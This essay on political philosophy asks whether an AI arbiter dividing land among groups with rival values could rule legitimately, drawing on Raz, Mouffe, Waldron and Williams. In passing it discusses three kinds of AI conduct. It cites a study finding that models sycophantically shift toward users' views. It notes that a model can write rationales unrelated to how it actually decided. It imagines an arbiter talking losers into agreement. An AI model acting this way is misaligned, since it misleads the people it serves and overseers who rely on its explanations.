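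More testing couldn't by itself settle whether a neutral judge is possible, which depends on the earlier arguments about standards, baselines and who counts as a party. To say that a model leans, a researcher needs a midpoint, and somebody who rejects that midpoint can reject the result. A model that scored exactly zero on every test would be neutral by the tests' standards, but Perry could still ask what justifies those standards.

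GPT's balanced Swedish texts don't refute those arguments either, because describing a disagreement fairly is easier than deciding it. One of the 107 proposals was to protect more of Sweden's forest. A model can write a balanced page about that and leave the decision to voters. An arbiter with 900 square kilometres to divide would also have to draw the boundary.

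## What follows if no judge is neutral

Wherever the arbiter draws the boundary, somebody will lose land for a reason they reject. Some critics of neutrality conclude that the preservationists have no reason to obey such a ruling except that someone can force them to.

Critics who say a ruling isn't neutral may mean that it is arbitrary or that it is illegitimate, and these are different faults. A burglar who divides his loot among the poor according to a sound theory of justice isn't acting arbitrarily, but he has no right to divide it. When two football captains let a referee toss a coin for the kick-off, the result is arbitrary but legitimate.

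### From partiality to power

The argument starts from the claim that any standard able to settle a deep conflict has opponents. Their own values give them no reason to accept it, so it can bind them only by force. This conclusion also requires the premise that a ruling has authority over people only if it rests on something they all accept. Many liberals looked for neutral ground because they believed this premise. Critics who agree with Fish that there is no such ground, and infer that liberal law is mere power, believe it too.

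Anyone who denies that a ruling must be neutral to be binding can admit that a ruling is partial and still ask what else might make it binding. Raz, for example, rejected neutrality but developed one of the best-known theories of legitimate authority.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, comes close to drawing the inference. She argues that every procedure carries ethical commitments, that every consensus is a temporary result of power that excludes somebody, and that legitimacy always rests on "some form of successful power". Rawls and Habermas each tried to mark off a part of politics where reasonable people could agree without excluding anyone, and she thinks both failed.

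But Mouffe denies that all power is legitimate. She says that any power that imposes itself has been recognised as legitimate "in some quarters", which is a weak condition, since a dictator's police recognise his rule. She relies on liberty and equality to tell a democracy from a dictatorship. People who share these values but interpret them differently are adversaries, who fight each other's ideas without questioning each other's right to defend them. So Mouffe also has a standard that some people oppose, but she doesn't conclude that democracy is no better than tyranny. She asks only that people who draw the limits of acceptable politics admit that they are making a political choice.

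### Agreement

If all three groups promise to obey the arbiter before they know how it will rule, the losers are bound by their own promise, whatever standard the arbiter uses. An AI could get its authority this way, as commercial arbitrators do. But Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) find in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that automated systems for decisions such as bail and university admissions often fail a test of consent, because people can't see how the systems work and can't avoid them.

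Consent also means little if refusing would be a disaster. If the alternative to the arbiter is a war that the preservationists expect to leave them only 50 square kilometres, they will sign almost anything. David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority just because he is free to jump into the sea.

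General approval is weaker evidence than consent. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until they learned what the companies had been doing. People also become reluctant to question an institution once it is part of daily life, so they might accept an AI arbiter simply because they were used to it. Even a loser who signed could say that she didn't know the judge would count people and not groups, and her children could say that they never agreed to anything.

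### Being right

Perhaps a ruling can bind people because it is correct. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that authorities exist to serve the people under them. An authority is legitimate over someone if two conditions are met. First, she would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following its directives than by deciding for herself. Second, getting the right answer on the matter is more important than deciding for herself, which might be true of choosing a medicine but not of choosing a husband.

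In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz models authority on an arbitrator, who should weigh the reasons that already apply to the two parties. His decision then replaces those reasons, so neither party can reopen the case by citing them. The arbitrator must help the parties do what they have reason to do, but this doesn't require him to be neutral between conceptions of the good.

An AI could pass this test on many questions about the land, such as where it will flood. It could also pass by preventing a war, since every group, by its own standards, prefers equal land per person to a fight. But the perfectionist ruling gave the hedonists less land than they would expect from a fight, so it has authority over them only if they are wrong about the forest. For Raz, their being wrong could be enough, because the reasons that apply to people are the ones they really have, not the ones they think they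 have.

The hedonists can reply that they have no way of telling. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani argues that Raz's view requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and criticises the view on this ground. People can check an AI's flood forecasts against the floods, but they can't check its judgments about the worth of forests in the same way unless they first agree which of its past judgments were right.

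The losers can also object that being right doesn't give anyone the authority to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt ask why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set somebody's bail conditions. Joe might set fairer ones, but nobody appointed him. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that justifying a decision doesn't show that someone reached it properly or had the authority to make it. In *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues that Raz's test doesn't correctly identify when a democracy's authority is legitimate. For instance, the citizens of a badly governed democracy don't have to obey a foreign government just because it would pass better laws.

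In November 2026, Mills (2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*) reported a common view inside Anthropic that superintelligent AI should have some decision-making power. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman objected. Wang said, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," and Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also distinguished letting AI govern from letting it do a task such as driving a car (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).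 An AI that arbitrated between value systems would be much closer to governing.

### A fair process

Jeremy Waldron wants a way to settle who decides that doesn't depend on who is right. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that people who disagree about justice still need common laws, and that majority voting respects them by giving each person's opinion the same weight. He opposes letting judges overrule elected legislatures on rights. Judges disagree about rights too, and they also settle their disagreements by majority vote, with far fewer voters.

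Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. People tend to mistake their own interests for everyone's, so if a few people decide what equality requires, the rest can reasonably suspect that their interests counted for less. This argument is weaker against an arbiter with no interests of its own, though the arbiter may have learned its view of equality from people who have that tendency.

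Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain that we can't justify an AI's values by showing that they are correct, because we don't know which values are. Democratic approaches try to fill this "justificatory gap" by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither voters nor experts are enough alone. In one combination they describe, the public says which considerations matter and experts add any it has missed.

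Voters could authorise an AI arbiter and keep the power to remove it. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, but they warn that automation can shift power to people nobody authorised. When American courts began using COMPAS, a program that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial, its maker Northpointe gained influence over a decision that had belonged to the state.

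Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) lists standards for anyone who exercises power, citing Waldron's work on the rule of law. These standards include treating like cases alike, giving people a chance to understand and contest decisions, and dismissing officials for persistent misconduct. An AI could meet some of them better than a court. It could listen to all 9,000 people at once, for as long as each wanted to talk. But the threat of dismissal works on a human judge because she wants to keep her job, and it wouldn't work on an arbiter with no stake. The people who built or appointed the arbiter, who do have stakes, would have to answer for its rulings.

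The preservationists, a ninth of the population, could complain that an equal vote does little for people who lose every time. Christiano thinks a democracy's authority is weaker over such a minority.

### Williams's demand

In an essay published in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Bernard Williams argued that a state's first task is to provide order, safety and the conditions for cooperation. A state that keeps order by terror becomes another danger to its subjects, so Williams thought a state must offer each person under its power a justification for that power, and that the power can't be its own justification. The Spartans offered no such justification to the helots, a people they had subjugated, and openly treated them as enemies. Williams considered this a continuing war rather than a form of government.

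The justification has to make sense to people in that time and place as a reason for someone to have authority. It doesn't have to be neutral or accepted by everyone. This is the best reply to the argument that a judge who isn't neutral is only exercising power, because many justifications that aren't neutral are still more than threats. The arbiter could tell the preservationists that builders would otherwise have taken the whole forest, that it counted each of them as one person, the same as everybody else, and that nobody may touch their 100 square kilometres. Someone who thinks forests shouldn't be divided up can still see that this is more than a threat.

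Williams added that people's acceptance of a power doesn't count if the power itself produced it. An AI arbiter could easily fail this test. If it kept talking to each loser until she agreed, it might have produced her agreement itself. The losers could also ask how many of them must find the justification intelligible, and Williams gave no exact answer.

An arbiter can draw on more than one of these sources of authority. Stone and Mittelstadt expect some automated decisions to get their legitimacy from consent and others from democratic authorisation. For the land, a signed agreement would be best if every group could safely refuse to sign. If any group can't, a vote to appoint the arbiter and a justification the losers can follow seem the most anyone could ask for.

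### A creed that gets nothing

Suppose 300 more people have a claim to the land. They believe the best life consists in mastering weaker creatures by hurting them, and they want to breed animals to torment. They keep their agreements and never harm other humans. Equal shares among all 9,300 people would give this group 29 square kilometres, but the arbiter finds their creed abhorrent and gives them nothing.

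This goes too far, because the creed's followers need somewhere to live as much as anyone else. The arbiter could give them the 29 square kilometres and forbid them to torment animals there. They would keep their share, though the creed itself would still get nothing. Political liberals would also protect that share, even if they thought the creed unreasonable.

The followers will say that land on those terms is useless to them, and the arbiter owes them some answer. But it can't owe them a reason they accept, because it imposed the ban on the grounds that the animals' pain matters, which their creed denies. They might accept a different reason, that the other groups outnumber them 30 to 1 and would burn down their farms, but that is a threat, and it isn't why the arbiter imposed the ban. A duty to give only reasons they accept would push the arbiter to be insincere.

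An arbiter that rules against a creed of tormenting animals can owe its followers a reason they understand. They know that animals feel pain, since tormenting them would otherwise be pointless, so they can follow the argument against their creed even if they reject it. If the arbiter told them only that their creed was "inconsistent with community values", it would be hiding its reason.

It also owes them a hearing, because people who find a way of life disgusting are often wrong about it. Romans accused early Christians of eating babies. In 1987, when a Santería church planned to open in Hialeah, Florida, the city passed ordinances against animal sacrifice. The US Supreme Court struck them down in 1993, partly because the city still let people kill animals for other reasons, such as food and sport. If the arbiter lets the hedonists eat meat from animals that spent their lives in cages, the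 300 could similarly ask why pain matters only when somebody enjoys causing it. The arbiter may have a good answer, or it may have to ban the cages too.

On appeal, a second judge could check the facts and whether the arbiter treated like cases alike. The followers will probably still lose, because the second judge will also think cruelty is wrong. They can then truthfully say that everyone who judged them opposed their creed from the start. But this doesn't wrong them, because a judge who was undecided about cruelty would be a worse judge. That defence isn't neutral either, and an honest arbiter would admit it.

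### What the remedies leave unsolved

If an arbiter publishes its standard, people can dispute the standard and predict the rulings. Publishing a bad standard doesn't improve it, and people still need to check that the arbiter applied the standard it published. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) compares AI systems to agents in economics, whose employers can't always see what they are doing. A system may have the right objective and still fail people if nobody can monitor its work. A language model can also write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its ruling.

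The parties could choose the arbiter themselves. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. This works partly because nobody knows for certain how a human will rule. With AI candidates, the hedonists could run each one on the facts of the case a thousand times and support whichever gave them the most land. The other groups would do the same, and choosing the arbiter would become the same dispute as dividing the land. They could all promise not to test the candidates, but each group would have to trust the others to keep the promise.

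A panel of arbiters with different standards would keep any one standard from deciding everything. Suppose one arbiter favours equal land per group, another equal land per person, and another equal satisfaction, and the panel averages their rulings. The table shows the result in square kilometres for the original three groups, before and after adding a second arbiter that favours equal land per person.

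| Panel | Hedonists | Observant | Preservationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter for each rule | 435 | 197 | 268 |
| Two arbiters that count people, one for each other rule | 476 | 198 | 226 |

One appointment is worth 41 square kilometres to the hedonists, so everybody will want to choose the panel. If each group names a member, somebody must first decide how many groups there are. And if the 300 lovers of cruelty may name a member, their creed will influence how everyone else's case is decided.

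A panel's vote may also be more likely to be right than a single judge's, but that depends on how reliable the judges are. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, it will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that the theorem also assumes that the judges are independent and that the question has a right answer. AI models that learned from much the same text are not independent, and people who turned to voting because they weren't sure there was a right answer can't simply assume that there is one.

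Reversible rulings limit the damage from a bad standard. The arbiter could lease out the land for ten years and forbid anyone to clear the forest during the lease. But the ban favours the preservationists, and the hedonists won't want to build a resort they may lose in ten years. The ruling also gets harder to reverse as families settle and children start school. LaCroix wants affected communities to be able to contest and reshape decisions about AI. But in predictive policing, where software uses past arrests to guide the police, LaCroix finds that the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the software.

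Some researchers want AI systems to keep disagreement visible. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who try to make AI serve people with different values, usually check whether a system's answers cover the range of people's views. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a system can pass this check by agreeing with each user in turn. Such an arbiter might assure the hedonists that pleasure matters most and the observant that obedience does, and each group would think the arbiter had sided with it.

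Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to admit the limits of its view, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for good reasons, not because a user insists. They devised a score for these behaviours and tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, with small samples of 198 and 100. Both models tended to move towards the user's opinion and did poorly at revising their positions for good reasons.

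Neuman worries that models will write polished reconciliations of views that are still opposed. An arbiter might rule that the three groups must share the valley in a spirit of mutual respect, without saying where the boundary is. It would do better to draw the boundary and publish the best case for the losers beside its verdict, as courts publish dissenting opinions. A later arbiter might find that case persuasive.

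This still leaves open what counts as a good reason to change a ruling, and Vishwarupe and colleagues ask whose idea of "principled" their own score reflects. Suppose an observant elder shows the arbiter a verse that forbids building on the northern slope, and the arbiter moves the boundary. Whoever writes the scoring rules has to decide whether revelation can be a reason, and therefore whether the arbiter has learned something or given in to pressure.
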